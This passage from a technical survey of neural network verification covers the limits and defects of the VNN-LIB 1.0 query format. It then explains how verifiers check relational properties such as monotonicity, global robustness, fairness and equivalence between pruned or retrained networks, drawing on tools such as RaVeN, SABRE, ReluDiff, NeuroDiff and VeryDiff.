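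In practice, users could not count on this. The LinearizeNN benchmark requires a controller's output to stay within a margin of a linear function of its inputs. This condition is purely linear, but the benchmark still works around VNN-LIB by adding a connection that copies the inputs to the network's output, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison. A few tools accepted more, including DNNF, which in 2021 could handle direct relations such as y > x. However, DNNF only searches for counterexamples and never proves a property.

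A cautious user will therefore use only a fixed range for each input, comparisons of an output with a constant or another output, and the connectives "and" and "or". A particular verifier may also accept a weighted sum of outputs, but adding a final layer that computes the sum works with more verifiers.

### Questions to ask of a property

It helps to write the property as a formula first, with every use of the network visible.

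1. How many runs does it mention? Count the uses of the network whose input can vary. Bounded output change mentions both f(x) and f(x₀), but x₀ is fixed, so f(x₀) is a number the user can compute in advance. Monotonicity compares f(x) with f(x′) for any two ordered inputs, so it needs two runs and doesn't fit.

2. How many networks does it mention? Version 1.0 assumes one, so comparing a network with its compressed copy is already too much.

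3. Does an output condition refer to the inputs? This is the LinearizeNN case, which the format seems to allow on paper but which its proposers could not use.

4. Does it mention quantities that are neither inputs nor outputs of the network? Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, give an example in which the user's quantities a₀ and a₁ must be positive, but the network receives a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁. The query has no place for a₀ and a₁, so the user must solve for them and write X_0 + X_1 > 0 and X_0 − X_1 > 0 instead. These conditions are linear, but they no longer describe a box.

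5. Does it need hidden values? Geng and colleagues' activation patterns constrain neurons inside the network, for which version 1.0 has no names.

6. Does it need nonlinear arithmetic? What matters here is the property, since the network itself may contain any function the verifier supports. Measuring distance by the largest change in any coordinate gives a box, but ordinary Euclidean distance involves squares. Daggitt and colleagues note that few verifiers support nonlinear constraints.

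7. Does it say "for every … there exists …"? An example is the statement that for every image there is some positive radius within which the class stays the same. A query can only ask whether suitable values exist, so it can refute a "for every" statement or confirm a "there exists" statement, but it can't nest one inside the other. Local robustness avoids the problem because the user chooses both the image and the radius. If a specification only joins separate statements with "and" or "or", each statement can have its own query.

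8. Does it cover many time steps? A controller's output changes the situation it sees next, so k steps require k runs and a model of the surroundings.

The table applies these questions to eight properties. Here f and g are networks.

| Property | Counterexample to look for | Runs | Networks | Obstacle in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | An x near x₀ for which another class scores at least as high | 1 | 1 | None |
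| ACAS Xu rule | An x in the given ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score | 1 | 1 | None |
| Monotonicity | x ≤ x′ with f(x) > f(x′) | 2 | 1 | Second run |
| Global robustness | Any x and x′ within ε of each other but in different classes | 2 | 1 | Second run |
| Equivalence | An x for which f(x) and g(x) differ by more than δ | 1 of each | 2 | Second network |
| Two-network chain | An x near x₀ for which g(f(x)) gives another class | 1 of each | 2 | Second network, fed by the first |
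| Power-flow constraint | A load near a known one for which the predicted flows do not balance | 1 | 1 | Squares, sines and cosines; refers to the input load |
| Closed control loop | A starting state that leads to an unsafe state within k steps | k | 1, plus a model of the surroundings | Repeated runs and the surroundings |

Whether a property fits a single-network query depends on its exact definition, not its name. The Collins RUL benchmark defines its monotonicity property around a given point, so one side of the comparison is a known number and the property needs only one run of the network. The four constraint types in the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf also differ in what they require. Power balance needs nonlinear functions, whereas a limit on a generator's output is a range and fits version 1.0 if the network predicts that output directly.

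A property that faces an obstacle may still be verifiable. All 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026 came with a version 1.0 query, including the merged networks of ml4acopf and cersyve. Daggitt and colleagues object that users who merge several networks into one file no longer verify the file they deploy.

### Defects in the definition of version 1.0

Even a property that passes every question can cause problems, because VNN-LIB 1.0 was never precisely defined. The first competition, in 2020, had little standardisation. Brix and colleagues report that the second made VNN-LIB and ONNX the common formats, and that a standard format for counterexamples followed in 2022. Demarchi and colleagues' paper, which researchers cite as the reference for version 1.0, appeared only in 2023 and describes the competition's format as a preliminary version.

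Work on a replacement became public in July 2025, when Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia asked for comments on a draft of VNN-LIB 2.0 (Daggitt (2025), in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*). The final version was released on 14 December (Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), although the competition's report dates it to 2026.

The first defect is that version 1.0 has no formal grammar, so no set of rules determines exactly which texts are valid queries. Every team had to write its own parser, which Roy and colleagues say led to mutually incompatible variants of the language. Competition files normally include declarations like those at the top of the two-neuron query, but Roy and colleagues' sample of version 1.0 has none.

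An inconsistency in the reference paper shows how variants can arise. Demarchi and colleagues allow an element of an array, such as an image, to be identified either by its row and column or by its position after the array is laid out in a single line. They describe the layout as going row by row, but their formula goes column by column. In an array of two rows and three columns, counting from zero, the second element of the top row is number 1 according to the description and number 2 according to the formula. The formula is probably a mistake, but a developer who implemented it would apply the pixel ranges to the wrong pixels.

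A tool's parser can also lack support for a constraint that a property needs. In 2026, the custom parser of a new tool called Agate did not support strict inequalities. The property that an output is at most some constant needs a strict inequality because its negation is that the output is greater than the constant.

Version 1.0 also lacks a formal semantics, which would define the mathematical question that each query represents. This matters most for whether the output condition describes safe outputs or violations. Demarchi and colleagues describe it as the safe zone in which the outputs should lie, but the competition treats the whole query as a description of a counterexample. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a car's cruise control, whose acceleration should stay between −3 and 1. On their reading, a file containing that range requires every input to produce an acceleration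 within it. Under the competition's rules, a verifier given the same file reports a violation if it finds any input that produces an acceleration in that range. Queries for competition tools should therefore be written to fit the competition's reading.

Without a semantics, nobody can prove that a verifier handles queries correctly or that a program generates them correctly. ONNX has the same weakness. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in one sentence without a mathematical definition. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX more precisely, but Roy and colleagues report that it had not announced a release date as of 2026.

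The third defect is the lack of number types. "Real" in the two-neuron query is a fixed part of the notation, so the user cannot replace it with a particular floating-point format. The upper limit of 0.7 cannot be represented exactly in binary floating point, so one verifier may use the exact decimal and another the nearest number the computer can store. They can then disagree about an input at the edge of the region even if neither has a bug.

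Finally, queries are long because the format cannot refer to an image as a whole, so each input needs its own lower and upper bound. A handwritten digit of 784 pixels needs 1,568 bounds, and the VGGNet16 benchmark needs 301,056 when all 150,528 of its inputs may change. The same condition takes one line of mathematics, but in the query a reader is unlikely to notice a wrong bound among thousands of correct ones.

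## Properties that compare two runs of one network

Monotonicity and global robustness don't fit a single-network query because each compares two runs whose inputs can both vary. Individual fairness has the same form. For a network f and any two inputs x and x′ in its domain, the three properties are:

- Monotonicity in input i: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).
- Global robustness: if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, then f gives x and x′ the same class.
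- Individual fairness: if x and x′ differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, then f gives them the same class.

Some versions of fairness also let the other attributes differ slightly. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use the strict version, which requires the other attributes to be identical, but consider it overly simplistic. A network satisfies it automatically if the sensitive attribute isn't an input, even if a postcode reveals the same information.

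No condition on a single run can express these properties, because such a condition only specifies which outputs are acceptable for each input. Suppose such a condition captured monotonicity for networks whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. Every constant network is monotone, so every output between 0 and 1 would have to be acceptable for every input. The condition would then allow all networks, including the decreasing one f(x) = 1 − x. The same argument works for robustness and fairness, because constant networks are also robust and fair.

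### Why plain global robustness fails

Global robustness, as defined above, is too strict to be useful. When the inputs form a box, only a classifier that gives every input the same class can satisfy it, however small ε is. If two inputs belong to different classes, the straight line between them can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The two ends of at least one step must then belong to different classes, which makes them a counterexample. In the two-neuron network from the first section, for example, (0.5, 0.001) and (0.5, −0.001) belong to different classes.

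One fix is to limit how much each score can change between nearby inputs x and x′, so that |f(x)[i] − f(x′)[i]| ≤ δ. This suits a controller, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that it doesn't establish whether a classifier's decision changes. Another is to add a class meaning "not robust here", which the network may return near a decision boundary.

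A third repair requires stability only where the network is confident. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up. They call a network δ-globally robust for a class if, whenever it assigns an input to that class with a margin of at least δ, no allowed change to the input alters the decision. They look for the smallest such δ. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues instead use the highest probability from softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If this probability exceeds a threshold κ for x, the network must give every admissible x′ the same class as x.

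The threshold for the two-neuron network is 2ε. When neither input changes by more than ε, the margin changes by at most 2ε, so any input with a margin above 2ε keeps its class. No lower threshold works, because the input (0.5, ε) has a margin of 2ε and moving it to (0.5, 0) produces a tie. At (0.6, 0.4), the threshold guarantees the class for every ε below 0.4, the same radius the local analysis gave. In general, a global threshold guarantees less than a local analysis would, because it depends on the worst input anywhere in the domain.

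That worst input may be meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen include such inputs because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network that is never confident trivially satisfies confidence-based definitions. They regard this as a problem of calibration, meaning how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, and leave it to other research.

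### Self-composition

Self-composition turns a property of two runs into a property of one larger network. Suppose the user wants to prove that a network f with a single input between 0 and 1 is monotone. The construction has four steps.

1. Build an input stage that takes two numbers a and b between 0 and 1 and returns x = min(a, b) and x′ = max(a, b). It produces every ordered pair and no others.
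2. Place two copies of f side by side, with the same weights, and feed x to one and x′ to the other.
3. Add an output stage that computes s = f(x′) − f(x).
4. Ask a verifier for values of a and b between 0 and 1 that make s negative.

If the answer is unsat, f is monotone. If it is sat, the input stage converts a and b into a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. The input stage is necessary because the standard query needs a box, but x ≤ x′ describes a triangle. It uses only ordinary network operations, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

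Boetius and Leue give this construction in a general form and prove that the merged network satisfies its single-run property exactly when f satisfies the original one. The two extra stages involve no training or approximation. For global robustness with a limit on the scores, the input stage takes x and a change t whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε, and returns x and x + t, clipped to the domain. The output stage subtracts the largest score difference from the permitted δ. For fairness, the input stage takes one person's data and produces a version for each value of the sensitive attribute, so an attribute with five values requires five copies of f. The output stage can also check statements containing "and" and "or" by computing a minimum for each "and" and a maximum for each "or".

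Their monotonicity example for a network with several inputs needs a correction. It orders the two values of input i but lets the other inputs differ freely between the runs. When two runs have the same value of input i, the ordering holds in both directions, so their outputs must be equal. Only a network that ignores every other input can satisfy this. To get ordinary monotonicity, the input stage should send the same values of the other inputs to both copies of the network.

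Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work and suggested trying α,β-CROWN, which can already read networks with this kind of branching structure. They proved that the translation is correct, but did not show whether a verifier can answer the resulting query in reasonable time.

### What separate bounds lose

A monotone network with one neuron shows why this is difficult. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) with 0 ≤ x ≤ x′ ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic on each copy separately bounds both f(x) and f(x′) between 0 and 1, so it bounds the difference f(x′) − f(x) only between −1 and 1, which leaves monotonicity undecided. As in the two-neuron example, the lower bound combines two extremes that never occur together, here f(x) = 1 and f(x′) = 0.

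A verifier that tracks the difference starts from x′ − x, which lies between 0 and 1. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so f(x′) − f(x) also lies between 0 and 1, which proves that f is monotone.

Linear bound propagation would succeed here too, because both neurons are stable. It fails if the domain runs from −1 to 1. The verifier then bounds f(x′) from below by αx′ and f(x) from above by ½(x + 1). Even with the constraint x ≤ x′ and the best slope, α = ½, these bounds only prove that f(x′) − f(x) is at least −½. Tracking the difference directly still works. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or widens the gap between them, so f(x′) − f(x) lies between 0 and x′ − x.

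*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier RaVeN applies this idea throughout a network. For each neuron, RaVeN bounds the value in each run and the difference between the two values, which Fukuda and colleagues call a relational neuron. A layer's weights act on differences as they do on values, except that the added constants cancel. At a ReLU, suppose the difference d between the incoming sums lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The difference between the outputs then lies between 0 and d. RaVeN encloses the possible output differences between two straight lines, an upper one from (l, 0) to (u, u) and a lower one from (l, l) to (u, 0).

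When two copies of a network are merged into one file, nothing in the file identifies which neurons correspond. Roy and colleagues criticise merging because this stops verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB lets a query declare that two networks are equal, which gives the verifier this correspondence directly.

### What else the second copy costs

If one run of the network has k unstable neurons, two runs have 2k, so the worst-case number of cases rises from 2ᵏ to 2²ᵏ. For k = 20, that is an increase from about a million to about a trillion.

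A global property also covers a larger region, so k itself grows. Fukuda and colleagues measured a related effect in two copies of a network for handwritten digits, which together have 2,068 ReLUs. On average, about 17 ReLUs were unstable when an eighth of the pixels could vary, and 406 were unstable when all of them could.

Attacks that search for counterexamples, such as projected gradient descent, normally start from a given image, but a global property doesn't specify one. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore start from 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins. Their attack adjusts each input and its perturbation together to find a high-margin input that the perturbation can still push into another class.

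### Results with confidence thresholds

Athavale and colleagues built their method on Marabou. They duplicate the network's variables and constraints, then add constraints that keep the two inputs close. Marabou accepts these constraints directly, so they don't need a separate input stage. They run one query per class. Softmax was the main obstacle, because it uses exponentials and Marabou handles only piecewise-linear functions. They replaced it with an approximation made of 35 linear segments, which is accurate for two classes. Its error can reach about 0.171 with three classes, which limits the method to networks with few classes.

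The experiments used four networks, each with at most 50 neurons, trained on data about credit risk, income, law exams and reoffending. For the credit network, Marabou found counterexamples to robustness at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large input changes. A binary search located the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds.

For the other three networks, Athavale and colleagues report proofs at all confidence levels above 0.5, each taking at most 50 seconds. These proofs may mean less than they appear to, because the income and law-exam networks have only two classes. The higher probability is therefore never below 0.5, and the threshold excludes almost nothing. By the boundary argument, such a network can satisfy the property only if small steps practically never lead from one class to the other, perhaps because it almost always predicts the same class.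 The networks' accuracies of 77 and 94 percent do not rule this out, since always predicting the more common class gives high accuracy when that class makes up most of the data.

Marabou proved the credit network fair with respect to gender and age in 10 to 12 seconds each. The reoffending network, trained on the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, was unfair with respect to gender at every confidence level tested. Marabou proved this network fair with respect to ethnicity only above a confidence of 0.999, and the proof took nearly three hours. The highest confidence of any confirmed counterexample was 0.969, and the range between 0.969 and 0.999 remains undecided because of the softmax approximation.

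Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen worked with larger networks, of 20 to 2,077 neurons. Their tool, VHAGaR, encodes both runs as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which a 0-or-1 variable records whether each ReLU is active. It searches for the highest margin at which an allowed change can still alter the class. The solver tightens upper and lower bounds on this margin, so stopping it early still gives a valid range.

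VHAGaR also uses relations between the two runs. If the allowed change blackens one square of an image, every first-layer neuron with no input from the square has the same value in both runs, so one 0/1 variable can serve for both. Where a pixel can only get darker, the sign of its weight determines whether a neuron's value can rise or fall, and VHAGaR passes this on to later layers. These relations can make verification much faster. With a 3 × 3 black square near the centre of a digit, a version without them still had a wide range for the threshold after three hours, while adding them gave the exact threshold in 0.9 minutes.

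The table shows some of the results for two digit classifiers, averaged over pairs of classes. Margins are percentages of the highest margin that any input can reach for the class. The dataset column gives the highest margin among actual images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen added a binary search over thresholds to Marabou and allowed it three hours.

| Neurons | Allowed change | Threshold found by VHAGaR | Minutes | Highest margin in dataset | Range left by Marabou |
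|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,077 | Every pixel, up to 0.05 | 25 | 4.9 | 42 | 0–304 |
| 550 | Every pixel, up to 0.05 | 23–44 | 180 | 30 | 3–181 |
| 550 | Every pixel, up to 0.1 | 49–59 | 166 | 30 | 17–202 |
| 550 | Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9 | 0.8 | 30 | 4–300 |
| 550 | Rotation by 10 degrees | 80–81 | 1.6 | 30 | 33–155 |

Marabou's upper limits are all above 100, so it didn't establish any useful threshold. VHAGaR's ranges are much tighter, but a threshold is useful only if real images exceed it. In the rotation row, the network's class is safe only at margins above about 80, while the most confident real image reaches 30 on average, so the guarantee is correct but covers essentially no digits. The threshold for the corner square is 9, which is low enough for many real images to exceed. For small changes to every pixel, some images also exceed the 2,077-neuron network's threshold,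 and VHAGaR finished much sooner on this network than on the 550-neuron network.

### Splitting on differences

RaVeN's bounds are fast to compute but can be too loose to settle a query. Verifiers usually tighten such bounds by splitting on the sign of a neuron's sum. RABBit, an earlier relational verifier, does this for universal adversarial perturbations, where one fixed change must fool the network on many inputs. SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, instead splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's sums in the two runs. One subproblem assumes that the sum is at least as large in the first run as in the second, and the other assumes the reverse. This split removes much of the area between RaVeN's two lines.

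Fukuda and colleagues evaluated SABRE on 817 problems in which the property to verify limits how much one output may change between nearby inputs. SABRE starts with RaVeN and splits only if RaVeN fails. They also built two baselines that split on individual neurons, because RABBit can't handle this property. The last column of the table gives the better of the two.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual neurons |
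|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 102 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, clearly more than RaVeN alone but still only 39 percent of the total. The time limits ranged from seven minutes to two hours, and the networks were small, with 305 to 9,518 neurons.

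SABRE did worse than individual splitting on CIFAR-10, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close. At a distance of 1/256, SABRE added 5 solutions and individual splitting added 16, while at 3/256 SABRE added 8 and individual splitting added 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input differences produce narrow bounds on the relational neurons, so a split removes little error. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more unstable neurons than the others.

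Splitting on differences also has the theoretical drawback of making SABRE incomplete. Even when d is known to be positive, the output difference can be anywhere between 0 and d, so some error remains after SABRE has split every relational neuron. Splitting on individual neurons avoids this because it can eventually make both runs linear.

Properties called "global" also differ in how much of the input space they cover. For ACAS Xu, the two inputs can lie anywhere in the original benchmark's input ranges. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, both must lie within 12/256 of one chosen image. The image properties are still relational because both inputs vary, but like local robustness, they give no guarantee for images far from the chosen one.

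### Monotonicity in the competition

The NN4Sys and Collins RUL benchmarks both include monotonicity, but only NN4Sys has queries that compare two varying inputs. Its networks replace parts of computer systems, such as a database index. An index predicts where a key sits in a sorted table, so a larger key should never get an earlier position. To check this for all keys, a verifier has to let both keys vary. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the network file must therefore contain both runs, as in self-composition. CORA and nnenum, two tools designed for single networks, entered both benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

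In Collins RUL, a component's predicted remaining life should not rise as its condition worsens, but the benchmark checks this only around one known input x₀.

This local version is much weaker. Suppose x measures wear from 0 to 1 and a network predicts a remaining life of f(x) = ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5). At x₀ = 0, the prediction is 0.5. No other value of x gives a higher prediction, so the network passes the local check. But the predicted life falls to 0 at x = 0.5 and climbs back to 0.5 at x = 1, so a badly worn component appears to recover. A two-run query would find the fault through a pair such as x = 0.5 and x = 1. A local query at x₀ = 0.5 would also find it, but someone would have to choose that point.

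## Properties that compare two different networks

Engineers often change a network after testing it. Pruning removes weights or neurons, quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, and retraining adjusts the weights on new data. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In each case, the engineer wants to know whether the new network behaves like the old one.

Unlike most properties of networks, equivalence between a new network and an old one comes with a specification, because the old network gives an answer for every input. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) therefore count equivalence among the properties that are comparatively easy to formalise in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. However, a new network that is equivalent to the old one also repeats its mistakes.

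### What counts as the same behaviour

Let f be the old network, g the new one and X the input region. Three definitions are common:

- Equality up to δ: for every x in X, each output of g is within δ of the same output of f.
- Equality of the top class: for every x in X, f and g predict the same class.
- Equality at high confidence: f and g predict the same class for every x in X to which f assigns a class with probability at least κ.

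(Teuber and colleagues write ε for the tolerance and δ for the confidence threshold.)

Equality up to δ suits a controller or a network that predicts a quantity, but it does not guarantee that two classifiers predict the same class. If f gives two classes the scores 1.00 and 0.99 and g gives them 0.99 and 1.00, the networks are equal up to 0.01 but predict different classes. The margin between two classes can shrink by at most 2δ from f to g, so g predicts the same class as f wherever f's margin exceeds 2δ. Some proofs about f therefore also apply to g. If f has a margin of at least 0.5 everywhere around an image, and the networks are equal up to 0.2 there, then g has a margin of at least 0.1 and is also robust around that image.

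Equality of the top class is closer to what a classifier's user wants, but it is almost always false over a large region. Pruning moves the boundaries between classes at least slightly, and any input between the old boundary and the new one is a counterexample. Earlier work therefore proved this equality only in small regions around individual data points. The definition also depends only on which class scores highest, so g could multiply every score by ten and still satisfy it.

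The confidence threshold excludes inputs near f's decision boundaries, as in Athavale and colleagues' robustness property, so equality could hold over a large region. Here the confidence comes from the old network, which the user presumably already trusts.

### Bounding the difference layer by layer

One way to compare f and g is to merge them into a single network that outputs f(x) − g(x), much as self-composition merges two copies of one network. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried this on the easiest case, in which f and g are identical and the difference is always zero. ReluVal, a single-network verifier that splits the input region, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which propagates bounds without splitting, could not complete the proof however long it ran. The researchers' own tool, ReluDiff, took less than a second because it bounds the difference between the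 networks directly, an approach they call differential verification.

Let f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(0.9x), with x between −1 and 1. Bounding each network separately gives a range of 0 to 1 for f and 0 to 0.9 for g, which only shows that f − g lies between −0.9 and 1. A differential verifier first subtracts the inputs to the two ReLUs, which gives x − 0.9x = 0.1x, a value between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so f − g also lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The true range is 0 to 0.1, because both networks return zero when x is negative.

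For deeper networks, the verifier goes through both networks in lockstep:

1. It bounds the value of every neuron in f and in g, as it would for a single network.
2. It bounds the difference between the weighted sums of each pair of corresponding neurons. Suppose a connection has weight w in f and w′ in g, and carries the values h and h′. Its contribution to the difference is wh − w′h′ = w(h − h′) + (w − w′)h′. The first term scales the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight.
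3. It passes the difference through the ReLUs. If both neurons are active, the difference stays the same, and if both are inactive, it becomes zero. If only one is inactive, the difference is the other neuron's output, with a minus sign if that neuron belongs to g. In the remaining cases, at least one neuron is unstable and the other is not inactive, so the verifier has to approximate.
4. At the output, it compares the bounds with δ. If they are too wide, it splits the input region and repeats the procedure on each part.

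As an example of the second step, if a new layer multiplies the output of f by 2 and that of g by 1.9, the new difference is 2 times the old difference plus 0.1 times the output of g. The old difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the output of g lies between 0 and 0.9, so the new difference lies between −0.2 and 0.29. Subtracting separate intervals for the two outputs gives −1.71 to 2, and the true range is 0 to 0.29.

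The verifier still needs bounds on each network because h′ appears in the formula's second term. RaVeN, which verifies properties over two runs of one network, has no such term because it assumes both runs use the same weights.

Splitting helps here as well. If the verifier splits the original example's input range at x = 0, both neurons are inactive in the left half and active in the right half. The difference is then exactly 0 on the left and 0.1x on the right, which gives the true range. With many inputs, the verifier must choose which one to split. ReluDiff picks the input that seems to have the most influence on the difference between the networks, which may not be the one that most affects either network's output.

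### ReluDiff and its successors

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and identifying human activity from phone sensors. They paired each network with a copy whose weights were truncated from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while ReluVal proved 413. For one ACAS Xu input region, ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in 47 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours. But on the largest network, with four layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could change by 3 grey levels out of 255.

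ReluDiff's main weakness was its handling of unstable neurons. It often replaced their differences with fixed numbers, so the analysis of later layers could no longer use how those differences depended on the input. Its published rule for two unstable neurons also used the difference for only one end of the range. In the example above, that rule would put g − f between −0.1 and 0.9. A footnote gives a tighter rule that lowers the upper limit to 0.1, but Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper.

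*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020), a second tool from the same year, keeps these differences as linear expressions. It also gives some unstable neurons their own symbols, so that later layers can partly cancel the error. In one example, the researchers rounded the weights of a small network with two hidden layers to whole numbers. Bounding the two networks separately puts the output difference between −21.83 and 21.12, and ReluDiff narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56. The linear expressions narrow it further to between −1.97 and 1.42, and adding the extra symbols gives −1.65 to 1.18.

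On ACAS Xu with a tolerance of 0.01, NeuroDiff completed 138 of 143 proofs in total, while an improved version of ReluDiff completed 91. On the largest digit network, with 24 pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 properties and the improved ReluDiff proved one. NeuroDiff was also more than 1,000 times faster on many tasks.

Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, which represents values as zonotopes, meaning that each value is a linear expression in the inputs plus bounded error terms. In the example, VeryDiff's rule represents f − g as 0.05x plus an error between −0.05 and 0.05. The range is still −0.1 to 0.1, but the analysis of the next layer can use the 0.05x term.

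They also ran VeryDiff without the separate bounds on the difference, which shows how much those bounds contribute. The table lists how many properties each version proved.

| Property | Second network | With difference bounds | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality up to 0.05 | ACAS Xu, pruned | 150 | 149 |
| Equality up to 1 | Digits, 5 percent of neurons pruned | 352 | 23 |
| Equality up to 1 | Digits, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |
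| Same top class | Digits, 5 percent of neurons pruned | 885 | 895 |
| Same top class | Digits, pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Same class at high confidence | Particle jets, pruned and retrained | 77 | 73 |
| Same class at high confidence | Rice varieties, pruned | 236 | 200 |
| Same class at high confidence | Rice varieties, pruned and retrained | 347 | 339 |

The difference bounds helped little on ACAS Xu, presumably because splitting five inputs is fast enough to make up for loose bounds. They were essential on images, where splitting is much less effective. They also still worked after retraining had changed the weights, although most of the 3,200 queries about the pruned and retrained digit networks remained undecided.

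VeryDiff did better than general-purpose verifiers running on merged networks. α,β-CROWN, the strongest of them, proved 121 properties on ACAS Xu, 175 on the digit networks with 5 percent pruning and 18 on the particle networks. On the particle queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was a median of 325 times faster. But the researchers ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor thread without a GPU, so the speed-ups are a poor guide to how it performs on its usual hardware. Even without difference bounds, VeryDiff proved 73 of the particle properties, so most of its lead there must come from other parts of the tool. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

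The comparison with NeuroDiff required a weaker property, because NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, usually the predicted class. On that property, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu queries to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 digit queries to NeuroDiff's 410. The digit networks had up to three layers of 1,024 neurons.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) has since applied VeryDiff's method to two runs of one network. When both runs receive the same input, the bounds on their difference are exactly zero.

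### Why confidence matters when comparing classes

In the table, difference bounds slightly reduced the number of top-class proofs. Teuber and colleagues had expected the bounds to help, but found a reason why they rarely can.

A verifier might prove that g's margin between two classes is always within r of f's. To show that the networks agree, it must prove that g's margin is at least 0 whenever f's is. But when f's margin is at least 0, the difference bound guarantees only that g's is at least −r. That is not enough unless r is zero, and computing r leaves less time for splitting. Teuber and colleagues argue that this problem affects differential verification in general, whatever shapes a tool uses for its bounds.

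A confidence threshold removes the problem by requiring g to predict the same class as f only where f is confident. If f gives a class a probability of at least κ, that class's score exceeds every other score by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)). This margin is 0 for κ = 0.5, about 2.2 for κ = 0.9 and about 4.6 for κ = 0.99. So if r is below 2.2, g must predict the same class as f wherever f is at least 90 percent confident.

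The margin condition is simpler than Athavale and colleagues' approximation of softmax, and it is exact for two classes. With more classes, it also includes some inputs with confidence below κ, down to about 0.69 for five classes and κ = 0.9. A proof then covers more inputs than the user asked about, but a counterexample may have confidence below κ, so the verifier has to compute f's actual confidence on it.

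The particle networks classify jets of particles from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the first stage of filtering has to run on custom hardware under strict time limits. They have 16 inputs, five classes and between 40 and 160 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues pruned 10 to 50 percent of the neurons, retrained the networks briefly and tried several thresholds and regions, which gave 1,600 queries.

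VeryDiff found genuine counterexamples for 1,427 of them and proved 77. Many of the pruned networks were poor copies of the originals. One architecture fell from 75 percent accuracy to about 35 percent when it lost 30 percent of its neurons. For one network with 10 percent pruning, VeryDiff proved in 300 seconds that the two networks agree wherever the original is at least 90 percent confident. Without difference bounds, it had covered 19 percent of the region when it timed out after ten minutes. For three other networks, the lowest confidence threshold it could prove was 0.9999999, which covers almost no inputs.

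### When the structures do not match

Differential verification subtracts the value of each neuron in one network from the value of the matching neuron in the other, so both networks need the same number of layers and every neuron needs a match. This requirement is easy to meet after pruning, because the verifier can keep a removed neuron and set its incoming weights to zero. The verifier can also pad with zeros when one network has narrower layers.

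The two networks must also have similar weights. On the rice networks, difference bounds gave a median speed-up of more than 100 times when the total weight difference was below 20, and the method worked best when that difference was below 100. More pruning, retraining and layers increase the difference. The gains also shrank when the researchers moved from two hidden layers to four, partly because approximation errors at the ReLUs add up.

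Pairing neurons by position can fail even when two networks compute the same function. Swapping the neurons in the two-neuron network from the first section, along with their output connections, leaves its outputs unchanged. But a differential verifier comparing the original network with the swapped one subtracts x₁ − x₂ from x₁ + x₂, so it starts with a difference of 2x₂ instead of zero. The user can fix this by putting the neurons back in order, but if two networks were trained from different random weights, there may be no order that makes them similar.

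When a student network has fewer layers than its teacher, the layers of the two networks have no natural pairing. Daggitt and colleagues give teacher-student distillation as an example of a property that other specification languages could not express. One option is to merge the networks and use a general verifier. Two specialised tools also work without comparing weights. MILPEquiv encodes the problem as a mixed-integer program, and NNEquiv follows the linear pieces of both networks. On the pruned ACAS Xu networks, MILPEquiv proved 16 properties and NNEquiv proved 37, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN on merged networks.

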